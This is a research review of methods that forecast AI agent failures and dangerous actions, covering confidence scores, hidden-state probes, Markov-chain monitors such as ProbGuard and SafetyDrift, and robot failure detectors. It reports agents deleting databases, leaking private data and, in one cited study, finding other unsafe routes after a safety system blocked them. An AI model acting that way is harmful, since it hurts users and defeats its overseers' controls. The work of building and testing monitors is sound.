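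Observing an agent's behaviour may reveal more during a run than asking how confident it is. In a small experiment on BrowseComp, Li and colleagues used a newer model, GLM-5.1, to check GLM-4.7's runs for patterns such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through the runs, this gave an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for GLM-4.7's stated confidence. By the end, the agent's stated confidence did better, with an AUROC of 0.93 compared with 0.81 for the outside model.

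### Earlier warnings in coding tasks

Stated confidence was more useful midway through coding runs. Li and colleagues gave three of the models the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 and compared the AUROC of their confidence with its average on the three research benchmarks:

| Model and tasks | 20% of run | 50% | 70% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7, research | 0.576 | 0.594 | 0.625 | 0.852 |
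| GLM-4.7, command line | 0.660 | 0.717 | 0.716 | 0.789 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, research | 0.561 | 0.585 | 0.593 | 0.851 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, command line | 0.760 | 0.781 | 0.781 | 0.866 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, research | 0.533 | 0.583 | 0.532 | 0.855 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, command line | 0.674 | 0.655 | 0.710 | 0.851 |

Li and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because coding actions leave lasting changes. Searching the web alters nothing, so an agent that drops a line of search loses only the steps already taken. A command-line agent creates files and rewrites code, then has to work with the results or undo them, so trouble halfway through a run is more likely to persist. The agents did change direction less often on Terminal-Bench, with at least one switch in 50% of runs and an average of 2.1 switches per run.

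The explanation is plausible, but the two kinds of task differ in other ways. If some of the 89 tasks were obviously hard from the start, an agent could get a high AUROC just by stating low confidence on those. A cleaner test would be to make it easy for agents to undo their changes in half of the runs and check whether their early confidence became less informative.

An agent's stated confidence may also fail to warn of a mistake that the agent hasn't detected. The calendar agent assumed throughout that its times were local, so its stated confidence would probably have stayed high until the tests failed.

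### Training an agent to forecast its own outcome

Developers can also train an agent to state better forecasts. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, did this with Qwen2.5-7B in three text-based environments: household tasks (ALFWorld), adventure games (TextWorld) and a simulated online shop (WebShop). After each action, the agent stated its confidence that the whole run would succeed. The main version of the training rewarded it according to the outcome:

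reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

Here c is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and Y is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails. In a failed run, a confidence of 0.9 scores 0.19 and a confidence of 0.2 scores 0.96. As with training on outcome labels, an honest forecast scores highest on average.

On recorded runs, training raised the AUROC of the agent's stated confidence from 0.52 to 0.68 in ALFWorld, from 0.58 to 0.72 in TextWorld, and from 0.46 to 0.85 in WebShop. A predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output scored 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80, beating the trained agent's confidence in ALFWorld and TextWorld. After Hathidara adjusted the confidence scores for both variables, the trained agent still scored 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, while the untrained one was near chance, so training had added some information beyond step number and output length.

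Hathidara also trained agents live in ALFWorld. Over the first three steps, the AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, depending on the exact reward. Most of the gain came from recognising earlier which tasks the agent would fail, rather than which attempts were going badly.

In the untrained agent, low entropy predicted success better than stated confidence did. Training on recorded runs cut average entropy roughly sixfold and lowered entropy's AUROC to below chance, at 0.40 in TextWorld and 0.43 in WebShop. The trained agent tended to be more certain of its words in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded. A developer who relies on an entropy threshold would therefore need to retest it whenever the model changes.

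### Probing hidden states

As a language model processes each token, every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A linear probe is a small classifier that converts one hidden state h into a probability of failure:

p = σ(w · h + b)

The probe multiplies each number in h by its weight in w, adds the results and a constant b, and uses the function σ from the previous section to turn the total into a probability. If a hidden state had only two numbers, 2 and −1, with weights of 0.5 and 1 and a constant of 0.4, the total would be 0.4 and the probability 0.60. Researchers fit w and b to the outcomes of finished runs without changing the language model.

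Ruan and colleagues trained probes on the hidden state at the last token of each action, when the agent has seen the latest observation and chosen its response. They picked one layer per model in advance and trained a separate probe for each of the first six rounds, using the runs still in progress at that round. The agents were three small models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-1.7B. Each made 800 runs in WebShop and 800 in TextCraft, where the agent crafts an item by following a series of recipes. The researchers scored each run with probes that had not been trained on the same task.

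In TextCraft, the probes were already informative at round 1, with an AUROC of 0.86 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.81 for Qwen3-1.7B. In WebShop, they took longer to become informative. The AUROC for Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.59 at round 1 to 0.90 at round 3 and exceeded 0.92 in later rounds, while the probe for Llama-3.2-3B stayed near chance for the first two rounds.

Ruan and colleagues compared the probes with a predictor that used simple external signs, such as the average token probability, the length of the action and the number of earlier error messages. This predictor was barely better than chance in round 1 and became useful only around rounds 3 and 4, after more than a third of the runs had finished. Adding these signs to the probe did not improve the abort rule based on it. Ruan and colleagues did not compare the probes with a trained monitor that reads the agent's text, such as StopLoss,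 so the probes' advantage over good external monitoring may be smaller.

At round 1 the agent has had little chance to go wrong, so a strong score may mean the probe is detecting how hard the task is for that model. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes on hidden states from before the model had written anything, so the probes could not have been detecting mistakes in the attempt. On mathematics problems, their probe for GPT-OSS-20B still predicted success with an AUROC of 0.78 when the model used little reasoning.

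Ruan and colleagues' scores also combine different tasks, so the same effect could contribute to them. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) warns that problem difficulty and the length of the model's reasoning can by themselves give a probe a good score. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared attempts at the same task, early probes performed close to chance.

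Results on small models may not carry over to stronger ones. When Lugoloobi and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort from low to high, its success rate on the mathematics problems rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A non-linear probe still reached 0.76 at high effort, so the activations evidently still contained the information, but a linear probe could no longer extract most of it.

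Probes' strong results early in a run are compatible with the weak results from stated confidence at that stage. Li and colleagues did not test probes, and their runs were much longer than those in TextCraft, where many runs end within two rounds, so round 1 may already be the halfway point. Testing probes on long web-research runs would show whether hidden states contain warning signs that are missing from agents' stated confidence.

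Monitors that read text lose information when models solve problems without visible reasoning, which frontier models increasingly do, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). This makes internal activations more important as warning signs. But to use a probe on live runs, a developer needs access to the model's internals and enough finished runs to train the probe, and has to refit it when the tasks change. Ruan and colleagues extracted their hidden states by replaying recorded runs, so they did not measure how much a live probe would slow an agent down.

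## Forecasting dangerous actions before they are taken

A developer can rerun a failed task but can't undo some of the harm an agent causes. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) lists wrong medication recommendations, unauthorised payments and collisions among the irreversible effects an agent's plan can have. A forecast of harm is useful only if it comes early enough for someone to prevent the harm, so lead time matters more here than saving computation.

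A rule check just before the action is enough to stop the calendar agent from deleting a live database, but a car needs an earlier warning because braking takes seconds. Last-moment checks can also miss harm that builds up over several steps. For example, an email sending a summary to a client can pass the check even if the agent copied other customers' private details into the summary ten steps earlier.

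### Markov chains

A developer can forecast dangerous actions with a Markov chain, a model in which the agent is always in one of a few states and the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. The developer chooses the states, labels every step of past runs with its state, and counts how often each state followed each other state.

Suppose the calendar agent has three possible states. It is safe while it works on a copy of the database, exposed while it has a live connection with permission to delete, and in violation once it has deleted the live database. Past runs give these probabilities for the next step:

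| Current state | Next: safe | Next: exposed | Next: violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Exposed | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Violated | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Nothing leads out of the violated state, because the deletion is permanent. Let r_h(i) be the chance that an agent now in state i reaches a violation within h steps. The agent makes one move and then has h − 1 steps left, so

r_h(i) = Σ P(i, j) × r_{h−1}(j)

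Here P(i, j) is the chance of moving from state i to state j, and the sum runs over all states j. The risk from the violated state is always 1. With no steps left, the risk from the other two states is 0.

With one step left, the risk is 0 from safe and 0.2 from exposed. With two steps, it is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 from safe and 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.30 from exposed. With three, it is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.092 from safe, and 0.3 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.2 = 0.362 from exposed. Repeating the calculation gives the risk over longer horizons:

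| Steps ahead | Risk from safe | Risk from exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 30.0% |
| 3 | 9.2% | 36.2% |
| 5 | 19.9% | 44.8% |
| 10 | 42.0% | 60.2% |

The horizon affects the alarms as much as the threshold does. With a threshold of 25% and a three-step horizon, the monitor raises an alarm when the agent connects to the live database. With a ten-step horizon, it raises one at the first step of every run. With no limit on the number of steps, the risk is 100% from both states, since an agent that never stops will eventually delete the database.

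### ProbGuard in kitchens and cars

ProbGuard, originally named Pro2Guard, builds its states from yes-or-no questions. For a household agent that must not run a microwave with a fork inside, the questions are whether the fork is in the microwave and whether the microwave is on. In an example from *ProbGuard*, the chance of eventually breaking this rule is 4% at the start and 34% once the fork is inside. With a user-set risk limit of 5%, ProbGuard raises the alarm two steps before the violation, while the agent can still take the fork out. A rule that reacts only when both conditions hold would be too late to prevent the violation.

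The example uses no fixed horizon. Its chain has an extra state for a finished task, so an agent can end a run without breaking the rule, and the risk doesn't rise to 100% as it does for the calendar agent.

The researchers tested interventions on SafeAgentBench, a set of simulated household tasks, with an agent built on GPT-4o mini. The results in the paper's first version depended heavily on what happened after an alarm. Stopping the agent whenever the predicted risk exceeded 10% kept it safe on 93.6% of the unsafe tasks, but it completed only 17.5% of tasks. Asking the agent to reconsider, with a different threshold, kept it safe on 65.4% of the unsafe tasks, and it completed 80.4% of tasks. Forecasting used 12% fewer tokens than AgentSpec, a system of rules that react when a violation is imminent or has already happened.

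For driving, the researchers used the Apollo simulator, whose software combines neural networks with hand-written control logic and contains no language model. The states record facts such as the colour of the traffic light, the car's speed and the distance to other vehicles. The researchers estimated each chain from 30 runs of one scenario, and then measured how long before a violation the predicted chance of staying safe fell below a threshold. They tried three thresholds:

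| Scenario | Below 30% | Below 50% | Below 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop for a yellow light | 15.84 s | 15.84 s | 15.84 s |
| Stop for a red light, first scenario | 13.41 s | 13.41 s | 13.41 s |
| Stop for a red light, second scenario | 0.01 s | 0.01 s | 15.15 s |
| Stop for a red light, third scenario | 6.22 s | 9.33 s | 21.06 s |
| Avoid a collision, first scenario | 0.34 s | 1.76 s | 23.87 s |
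| Avoid a collision, second scenario | 12.57 s | 23.02 s | 38.66 s |
| Yield in a traffic jam | 0.77 s | 0.77 s | 0.77 s |
| False-alarm rate | 0% | 75% | 100% |

The first version of the paper reported warnings of up to 38.66 seconds. That figure has no practical value because it comes from the strictest threshold, which also raises an alarm on every safe run. The longest warning without false alarms is 15.84 seconds, for the yellow-light rule. Even that overstates how far ahead the method predicts, because about ten of those seconds come from the rule's own deadline. A car that meets a yellow light with a stop line ahead has ten seconds to stop, and it violates the rule only if it has not stopped by then.

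At the threshold that produced no false alarms, one of the collision warnings came 0.34 seconds before the collision. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers almost five metres in that time, much less than it needs to stop.

The researchers also ran REDriver, an earlier monitor that measures how close a car is to breaking a rule. At its most sensitive setting, REDriver warned earlier than ProbGuard did at its 30% threshold in three scenarios, later in two, and at the same time in two. A more sensitive setting may also cause more false alarms, so this comparison doesn't settle which monitor is better. In driving, the researchers tested only the forecasts, so we don't know how many violations responding to the alarms would have prevented.

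### Data leaks built from harmless steps

*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) uses a Markov chain to forecast data leaks. Its monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve rules turn these facts into one of five states: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. An agent enters the violated state when it reads sensitive data and then does something irreversible over a network, such as sending an email.

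The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 357 times on 40 simulated tasks. They used 285 runs to estimate the transition probabilities, with a separate chain for each of four task categories, and kept the other 72 for testing. The monitor raised an alarm in 36 of the 38 test runs that ended in a violation, on average 3.7 steps before the violation. It also raised an alarm in 4 of the 34 safe runs, a false-positive rate of 11.8%.

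Two simpler monitors did much worse. A keyword rule that triggers when the agent uses a network tool or runs code with sensitive data caught 44.7% of the violating runs and flagged 55.9% of the safe ones. Claude Haiku, judging each step without seeing the earlier ones, caught 52.6% and flagged 38.2%.

However, the Markov monitor was also given the task category, and that information alone explains most of its success. Violations occurred in all 100 runs on research and communication tasks and 80 of the 100 on data handling, but in only 4 of the 90 on system administration and 2 of the 67 on debugging. Over all 357 runs, a monitor that raised an alarm at the start of every research and communication or data-handling task, regardless of what the agent did, would catch 180 of the 186 violations (96.8%) and flag 20 of the 171 safe runs (11.7%). Those rates are about the same as the Markov monitor's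 on its test runs.

The definition of a violation is also too broad. The monitor records that the agent sent an email after reading customer data, but doesn't check what the email contained, so an agent that removed every private detail before sending would still be counted as a violator. When the task is to read customer records and email a summary, the monitor may be predicting little more than that the agent will complete the task.

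Dhodapkar and Pishori conclude from their chain that every agent would eventually violate safety if it ran unsupervised forever. The chain has no state for a finished task, so this conclusion follows largely from how they built it. Their forecasts over a fixed number of steps are more informative. Dhodapkar and Pishori suggest responding to an alarm by blocking the action, warning the agent or asking a person, but they tested none of these responses.

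### Sampling the agent's next steps

*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) describes a monitor that forecasts violations without a Markov chain. The monitor has the agent's own language model generate several versions of the next three steps, then estimates the risk as the share of versions that break a rule. If 3 of 10 do, the estimated risk is 30%. When the estimate reaches a threshold, the monitor intervenes before the agent acts.

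The rules are written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, such as "package 2 must arrive before package 1". A program or a language model marks which events have occurred, and the monitor deduces what the rule still requires. Developers have to define the events in each rule, but they don't have to choose states for the forecast.

The researchers tested the monitor on simulated package delivery, cooking and science experiments, with 40 runs per method in each. They tried three interventions:

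- Generate five alternative actions and choose the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- Add a reminder of the threatened rule to the agent's prompt.
- Take the next action from a copy of the model that has instructions to obey the rules but not to complete the task.

For every combination of model and environment, at least one intervention reduced violations compared with no monitor, while the agents earned about the same task reward. Unlike the driving and data-leak studies, this experiment shows that acting on the forecasts can help. But choosing the best of three interventions after seeing the results makes the method look more dependable than it would be for a developer who has to choose in advance. The paper also reports no false-alarm rate or warning time, and a three-step forecast can't warn more than three steps ahead.

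The experiment had no group in which the monitor intervened without a forecast, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from predicting the right moment. The rule reminders, for example, might have worked just as well if the monitor had added them at every step.

The sampled futures also differ from real ones. The monitor generates all three steps without new observations, so it can't account for a tool that returns an error or a door that turns out to be locked. It also uses a higher temperature than the agent does when it acts, which makes the sampled choices more random. The resulting percentage may therefore differ from the agent's true chance of breaking a rule.

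Sampling is poorly suited to rare dangers. If an agent has a 5% chance of deleting a database within three steps, ten independent samples will contain no deletion about 60% of the time. More samples improve the estimate, but each one requires the model to generate three more steps.

### Robots have only seconds

Robotics researchers usually predict whether a robot will complete its task, not whether it will cause damage. Their results are still relevant to predicting harm, because a robot's movements have physical consequences and leave little time to respond. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), 56.7% of a real robot's failures were failed grasps, which happened on average 4.7 seconds into the run. A monitor has to gather evidence, raise an alarm and leave time for a response within those few seconds.

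FIPER, which Römer, Kobras and colleagues published in 2025, combines two warning signs of robot failure. One is how much the robot's observations differ from those in successful runs. The other is how widely its possible next movements vary. The developers set the alarm thresholds using only successful runs, so they don't need examples of every kind of failure.

*EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared FIPER with a clock that uses no sensors and raises an alarm when a run has lasted too long. The clock beat FIPER or came within 0.05 of it on four of five tasks in balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs that cause no alarm. On PushT, in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into place, FIPER caught 98.3% of failures but raised false alarms on 55.9% of successful runs. The clock caught every failure and raised false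 alarms on 5.9% of successful runs.

The clock does well because a run ends as soon as the robot succeeds, while failed runs on PushT continue to the step limit. In a separate experiment with 816 new runs, ending successful runs early rather than at the limit raised the clock's balanced accuracy from 0.500 to 0.965, although the clock uses no data about the robot. Its alarms also come late. Judging from the published scores, it detected failures on PushT about nine-tenths of the way to the step limit on average, compared with about a third for FIPER.

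FIPER's earlier alarms may not be accurate enough to be valuable. Among PushT runs still in progress at a quarter of the maximum length, its balanced accuracy was 0.533, which is not clearly better than chance. It did somewhat better on sorting (0.547) and stacking (0.601) tasks.

Li, Fan and colleagues also measured how much camera images improve a monitor that already has the robot's position and movements. Over 1,248 runs of two tasks, the images raised AUROC by only 0.0035. They had decided in advance that a gain below 0.02 would be too small to matter in practice.

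*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that predicts the situation that would follow a robot's proposed action, then estimates the risk of failure both in that situation and in the current one. Like sampling an agent's next steps, this can identify a dangerous action before the robot takes it.

### Acting on a robot's alarms

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, measured how late a response can still rescue a failing run. They saved the state of a simulated robot arm throughout each run, then restored each saved state several times and tried different responses from there.

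In one main setting, the robot failed in 66 of 481 runs. Only 14 of these failures included a saved point from which the robot had at least an even chance of success by simply continuing. That number rose to 34 when the robot could also use a scripted recovery, in which it paused, released the object if necessary and backed away before resuming. In those 34 runs, the median last recoverable point was step 64 of 220. A monitor that measured how long the arm had gone without moving much caught 88% of the failures, but its average alarm came at step 133.

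The researchers then calculated whether stopping and resetting the robot whenever the monitor raised an alarm would reduce the average cost of completing a task. They valued the time of a typical successful run at one-tenth of a reset. Under these assumptions, even a detector that caught every failure at the first step would reduce the cost only if it mistakenly stopped fewer than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs. The limit for the real monitor was 1.0%, but it stopped 7.25%.

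They also tested a monitor in the style of SAFE, a 2025 system by Gu, Ju and colleagues that predicts failure from the robot model's internal activations. A threshold chosen to give a 5% false-alarm rate gave 26.5% on new runs. In the two main settings, they found no monitor that clearly cost less than never intervening, but the SAFE-style monitor reduced costs in three of six tests on deliberately weakened robots, which failed more often.

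All the failures in this study were runs that reached the time limit, so the calculation leaves out damage. Including it could reverse the result. If each failure also caused damage equivalent to one reset, and the monitor's alarms came early enough to prevent it, the same formula would put the highest acceptable false-alarm rate for the real monitor at about 11% instead of 1.0%, above its actual rate of 7.25%. When failures do serious damage, a monitor can be worth using even if most of its alarms waste time, provided that they come early enough.

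### States that leave out the danger

A Markov chain can forecast only what its states describe. The first version of *ProbGuard* gives collision risks for a car turning left at a junction. The risk was 47% when the car was almost stationary with nobody in its way, 42% when it was moving faster with the way still clear, and only 57% when an oncoming car had right of way. If the states captured what causes a collision, these figures should differ much more. The paper suggests that hidden objects may explain the high risk for the slow car.

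The same state can also carry different risks in different tasks. When Dhodapkar and Pishori pooled all their tasks, the five-step risk was 46.3% from the mild state but 29.5% from the critical one. Many of the mild states came from communication tasks, which always ended in violations. Using a separate chain for each task category put the risks in the expected order, but the developer then needs enough runs of every category.

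A chain also ignores how the agent reached its current state. In the data-leak study, the current state alone predicted the next one correctly 75.3% of the time, while the last three states did so 83.6% of the time. However, a monitor that used the last two states caught the same share of violations and raised the same share of false alarms as one that used only the current state.

### Too few examples of harm

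The most dangerous transitions are often the rarest, so their probabilities are the hardest to estimate. Suppose an agent was exposed at 30 recorded steps and never committed a violation at the next step. Simple counting gives a violation probability of zero, which is too low. ProbGuard's household chains use Laplace smoothing, which adds one imaginary example of each possible transition. With three possible next states, the estimate becomes (0 + 1) / (30 + 3), or about 3%.

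That 3% comes from the imaginary example. Even if the true probability were 9.5%, 30 steps would contain no violation about one time in 20. *ProbGuard* calculates that estimating the risk to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence would take 185 to 1,016 runs. An error of ten points would be large for a user who wants to keep the risk below 5%. The paper's experiments used 30 runs per scenario, and it describes them as a test of practical usefulness rather than a guarantee.

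Researchers can get more examples by choosing situations in which violations are common, but they may learn little about ordinary use. More than half of the runs in the data-leak study ended in violations. If a company's agent leaked data in only one run out of 1,000, a monitor with the same recall and false-positive rate would raise about 124 false alarms for every leak it caught. Setting a better threshold can limit false alarms, but researchers would still need more examples of harm.

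### When the alarm changes the agent's behaviour

Developers usually estimate a chain from runs without a monitor. Once the monitor starts intervening, the agent may behave differently, in which case the chain's estimated probabilities no longer apply.

Suppose an alarm warns the calendar agent as soon as it connects to the live database. In the exposed state, the warning raises the agent's chance of disconnecting at the next step from 0.3 to 0.6 and lowers its chance of deleting the database from 0.2 to 0.05. The true three-step risk from that state is then about 8%, but a monitor using the old probabilities still estimates it at 36%, so it will keep interrupting an agent that has already responded to the warning. ProbGuard has this weakness because it builds its chain from runs collected before deployment and doesn't update it afterwards.

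The opposite error is more dangerous. An agent blocked from one forbidden route may find another harmful one that the monitor's states don't cover. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of customer-service agents in which a safety system blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is one study of one kind of work, but it shows why the number of blocked actions is a poor measure of safety. A developer can re-estimate the chain from runs with the monitor active, and count the violations and completed tasks in those runs.

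## Whether a predictor recognises a failing run or only a hard task

Most of the AUROC figures in the earlier sections are pooled, meaning they compare runs of many different tasks. They may therefore partly reflect how well a predictor recognises hard tasks rather than failing runs.

### Two tasks from Django

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues illustrate the problem with two bug reports for Django, a library for building websites. The same agent attempted each one ten times, solving django-10914 nine times and django-10973 once. A predictor that uses no information from the run could still assign every run its task's failure rate as the risk, which is 0.1 for django-10914 and 0.9 for django-10973.

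Ten of the 20 runs failed and ten succeeded, which gives 100 pairs of one failed and one successful run:

| Failed run | Successful run | Pairs | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| django-10973 | django-10914 | 9 × 9 = 81 | Right |
| django-10914 | django-10973 | 1 × 1 = 1 | Wrong |
| django-10973 | django-10973 | 9 × 1 = 9 | Tied |
| django-10914 | django-10914 | 1 × 9 = 9 | Tied |

A tie counts as half, so the pooled AUROC is (81 + 9) / 100, or 0.900. Within either task every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.500.

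Recall and precision have the same weakness. A monitor that raised an alarm on every run of django-10973 would catch nine of the ten failures and stop one of the ten successes, giving it 90% recall, 90% precision and a 10% false-positive rate. Restarting those runs would seldom help, since the agent solves that task one time in ten. The monitor would also miss the failed run of django-10914, where a fresh attempt would probably have succeeded.

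### Splitting the pooled score

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues call one model's attempts at one task a unit. If unit u has F_u failed runs and S_u successful ones, the share of pairs in which both runs come from the same unit is

w = Σ F_u S_u / (Σ F_u × Σ S_u)

and the pooled AUROC is a weighted average:

A_pooled = w × A_within + (1 − w) × A_cross

A_within is the within-task AUROC, averaged over units in proportion to their number of pairs. A_cross is the AUROC for pairs from different units. In the Django example, w is 18 / 100, A_within is 0.5 and A_cross is 81 / 82, which again gives 0.900.

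The share of pairs that compare runs of the same task shrinks quickly as the number of tasks grows. With 500 tasks, half like django-10914 and half like django-10973, 4,500 of 6.25 million pairs, or 0.07%, would be same-task pairs. In two real collections that each used a single model, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found same-task shares of 0.07% and 0.003%.

If a predictor went from guessing on 0.07% of the pairs to ranking them all correctly, and nothing else changed, its pooled AUROC would rise by less than 0.0004. In practice, a predictor that recognised failing runs would also rank more of the cross-task pairs correctly, which would raise its pooled AUROC further, but a predictor that only recognises hard tasks can reach the same score.

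The within-task score uses only tasks that the agent has both solved and failed, so it can't be measured on a benchmark with one attempt per task. If the agent has a 10% chance of solving a task, three attempts will include both a success and a failure 27% of the time, and ten attempts will do so 65% of the time.

### Comparing attempts at the same task

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used four public collections of repeated attempts. One of them, LiveClawBench, covers ten kinds of assistant work, and the other three contain coding tasks.

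| Collection | Models | Tasks | Runs | Units with both outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | Three Llama 3 models | 3,591 | 80,036 | 926 |
| SWE-rebench | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 6,306 | 67,074 | 1,741 |
| LiveClawBench | 17 models | 134 | 6,834 | 500 |
| Latent Programming Horizons | Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,000 | 377 |

The predictors learned from the first few turns of each run, and no task appeared in both training and testing. This prevents a predictor from memorising a task's failure rate, but the predictor can still learn what hard tasks tend to look like. A predictor given only the text of the bug report and the project's name, with nothing from the run itself, reached a pooled AUROC of 0.598 on SWE-agent and 0.616 on SWE-rebench.

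These are the results for SWE-agent:

| Evidence | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Difficulty only | 0.945 | 0.500 |

The difficulty-only score in the last row uses the same model's failure rate on its other attempts at the task. It easily beats every predictor that read the run, but it is useless for choosing between two attempts at the same task.

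Estimating a run's risk from the other attempts at the same task keeps the run's own outcome from leaking into the pooled score, but it invalidates the within-task score. One of the ten attempts at django-10914 failed. The failed run gets a risk of 0 because none of the other nine failed, while each successful run gets 0.11 because one of the other nine did. The failed run therefore looks safest, and the within-task AUROC is 0. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues avoid this by giving every attempt the task's overall failure rate when they compare attempts at the same task.

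On SWE-rebench, the within-task AUROC stayed at about 0.50 from turn 2 to turn 20, while the pooled AUROC was 0.66 to 0.67. On LiveClawBench, the within-task AUROC was 0.50 to 0.54 and the pooled AUROC was 0.73 to 0.75. The benchmark's own difficulty ratings and subject labels, which contain no information about the run, gave a higher pooled AUROC of 0.826. The failure rate on a task's other attempts gave 0.894, and adding everything the agent did in the current attempt raised this only to 0.923.

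The published monitors did no better early on. The rebuilt version of Cho and colleagues' finite-state predictor, which roughly matched the published score on complete runs, had a within-task AUROC of 0.507 after one turn. The researchers also ran the released version of EarlyEval, the decision-tree system, on SWE-rebench. Before the agent's first action, it had a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72, which came entirely from the task. Its within-task AUROC was 0.49 to 0.52 after one step and still below 0.58 at the end of the run.

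This distinction matters less for EarlyEval, which aims to make benchmarks cheaper, because a hard task is good evidence that the agent will fail. But the predictor could misjudge a new agent that solves tasks on which earlier agents failed. In Shi and colleagues' tests on SWE-bench Verified, stopping runs early changed an agent's measured success rate by 1.1 percentage points on average and left the ranking of 16 agents almost unchanged.

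### Hidden states and the size of the missing signal

A model's activations might contain warning signs that the run's text omits. To check, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues fed the recorded runs from Latent Programming Horizons back through the two models that had produced them and trained linear probes on the hidden states after turns 1, 3, 5 and 10. The average within-task AUROC was 0.509 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 0.513 for Laguna-XS.2. Only one combination of turn and layer differed significantly from chance, at 0.551.

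The probes could detect a signal, since their AUROC rose to 1.000 when the researchers planted a feature that encoded the outcome. The hidden states also contained plenty of other information, including which project the agent was working on. But three simple measures of the run's length so far had a higher pooled AUROC than the best Laguna probe at every checkpoint, by 0.03 to 0.09, even though their within-task AUROC was 0.50, which is chance.

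Early activations may still contain useful information despite these results. The Laguna data make a within-task AUROC of 0.554 or higher unlikely, but the tests could have missed a score of 0.53. The researchers left out Laguna runs longer than 16,000 tokens because of memory limits. They also tried only linear probes, although Lugoloobi and colleagues had found cases where a non-linear probe extracted much more.

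The researchers also acknowledge that errors in the benchmarks' outcome labels would pull the scores towards 0.50, although they calculate that there are too few errors to hide an AUROC of about 0.60. They note that within-task AUROC ignores every task that an agent always solves or always fails, and these are most of the tasks in these collections.

The data are mostly about coding, but Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also analysed 10,832 runs from tau2-bench, in which agents handle customer-service requests. They grouped the runs by subject area, model and agent setup. In the groups with enough mixed outcomes, predicting failure from the failure rate on other attempts at the same task gave a median pooled AUROC of 0.855. Pooled scores can therefore mislead in customer service too. They did not test any monitors on these runs, so monitors could still give better early warnings there than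 in coding.

### Later steps and weaker agents

Predictions for SWE-agent improve as a run goes on. Among the 63,657 runs that lasted at least ten turns, the within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 at turn 1 to 0.598 at turn 10, so the improvement is not just due to short runs dropping out. Training a predictor directly on pairs of attempts at the same task helped only a little, giving an AUROC of 0.547 at turn 5.

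*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) also found that differences between successful and failed runs emerge late. In the Toolathlon data, 22 models attempted 108 tool-use tasks three times each. For the 488 combinations of model and task with at least one success and one failure, Lee compared the tools the agent used with a standard set. This set contained the tools used in more than half of the successful runs by models from other families. Overlap is the number of tools in both sets divided by the number in either. If the standard set has four tools and the agent used three of them plus one other, the overlap is 3 / 5, or 0.6.

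Successful and failed runs had nearly the same overlap a tenth of the way through, with a difference of −0.002. The difference was 0.012 at the halfway point, which could still be chance, and 0.039 at the end. The measure is too crude to establish Lee's conclusion that agents drift into failure gradually instead of taking one wrong turn early on. Tasks take about 20 turns on average, so after a tenth of the run an agent has called only a tool or two, and the overlap can hardly differ. The overlap also doesn't reflect what the agent does with a tool, so the calendar agent's wrong assumption at step 12 would not change it. A live monitor couldn't use these checkpoints, or other tests at fractions of a run's final length, because that length isn't known until the run ends.

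Failures seem harder to predict in stronger agents. Across the 17 models on LiveClawBench, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found a correlation of −0.662 between a model's capability and the within-task AUROC for its runs. That AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model, and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. In the SWE-agent collection, the AUROC at turn 10 was 0.636 for the smallest Llama model and 0.569 for the largest.

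The scores for individual models are rough. LiveClawBench has about 29 mixed units per model, with three attempts each, so chance would typically move a model's score by about 0.08. The two strongest models' scores are therefore consistent with guessing. The trend across all 17 models is more reliable, but the models differ in more than capability, and the researchers treat the trend as an association.

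A plausible explanation is that weak agents fail visibly, by repeating commands or ignoring error messages, while strong agents more often work carefully from a wrong assumption. If so, monitors will perform better in tests on older or smaller models than on the best current agents. This would also help explain why the Llama runs became more predictable over time while those of the much stronger Qwen3-Coder-480B did not.

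### Why other studies found earlier warnings

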